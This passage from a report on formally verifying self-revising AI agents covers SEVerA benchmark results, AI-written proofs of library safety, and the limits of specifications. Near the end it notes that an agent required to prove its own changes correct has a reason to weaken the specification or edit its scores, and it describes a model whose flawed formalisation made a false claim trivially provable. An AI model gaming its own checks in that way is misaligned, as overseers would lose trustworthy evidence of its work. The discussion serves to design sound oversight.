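| DafnyBench | 79.2 | 89.1 | 7.9 | 0 |
| τ²-bench retail | 49.4 | 53.6 | 10.3 | 0 |
| τ²-bench airline | 44.7 | 52.6 | 25.5 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the same conditions define a violation and control what the agent may do. The higher scores are more informative, since they suggest that ruling out shortcuts led the planner to better agents, though the gains on τ²-bench are only three or four tasks each.

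The guarantee also held after training changed the model's weights. On a benchmark about turning word problems into formulas, training raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%, and the agent still never produced an invalid formula.

An agent can regress badly without breaking its specification. On the airline tasks, the fallback produced the final output 21.6% of the time, and an agent that always used the fallback would have solved only 5.4% of tasks. If an update made the model worse, the agent would use the fallback more often and help fewer customers while still meeting its specification. The specifications also set no limits on time or cost, so a new version could be too slow to be useful and still pass.

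The guarantee depends on several things that SEVerA does not check, including the facts that users supply about its library functions and the program that translates Dafny into Python. In 2 of 35 tasks about finding a formula to fit data, SEVerA found no program it could verify, so it produced no agent.

### What AI has made cheaper

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most developers of ordinary software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, where experts took years to prove about 8,700 lines of code correct.

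Language models have greatly reduced the work of writing formal proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives their total length. Nobody has to read all those lines to trust them. As Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025), a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

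Claude's proofs for the libraries started from existing tests that feed a program many inputs to try to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically turned these tests into formal specifications, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. The proofs cover 239 test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes and on a simplified model of the computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs rule out crashes and memory errors, but not wrong answers.

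A self-revising agent could use the same approach on its harness. A proof about a message format covers every message, so it can rule out a rare fault that a test on eight examples can miss. A proof that the rest of the program can read every reminder would have ruled out the fault that reduced Zheng and colleagues' agent's score to 6 of 80 tasks.

Proofs about compiled programs also help catch faults that a compiler introduces. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete compiled Linux program and points out that such a proof doesn't require a bug-free compiler. If a compiler inherited the wrong code for \v, no one could prove that its output contains the right code.

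### When nobody can write down the intended behaviour

A proof checker can't check whether the specification describes what people want. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

Language models often write poor specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which models described real software in a formal language. Their descriptions were almost always grammatical, but scored only about 46% for matching the software's behaviour. In another example, a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model specified that x was a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became trivially provable.

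An agent that has to prove its own changes correct has a reason to weaken the specification. People should write or review the specification, and the agent should not be able to edit it or its own scores.

For ordinary code, the old version can sometimes serve as the specification. A developer who can't say exactly what a file converter should do can still require a new version to give the same output as the old one for every valid file. This requirement rules out regressions on those files, but it also preserves the old converter's mistakes and is too strict for a change meant to alter the output.

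Many tasks for language models have no such specification. In Tank and Nama's public-works example, the agent took two numbers from the document and subtracted them correctly, but one was not the figure the question asked for. A verifier could have guaranteed that both numbers came from the document and that the subtraction was correct, and the answer would still have been wrong. Nobody can formally define the right figure for every possible question, so developers still need held-out tasks to detect such errors and stored versions to undo the changes that cause them.
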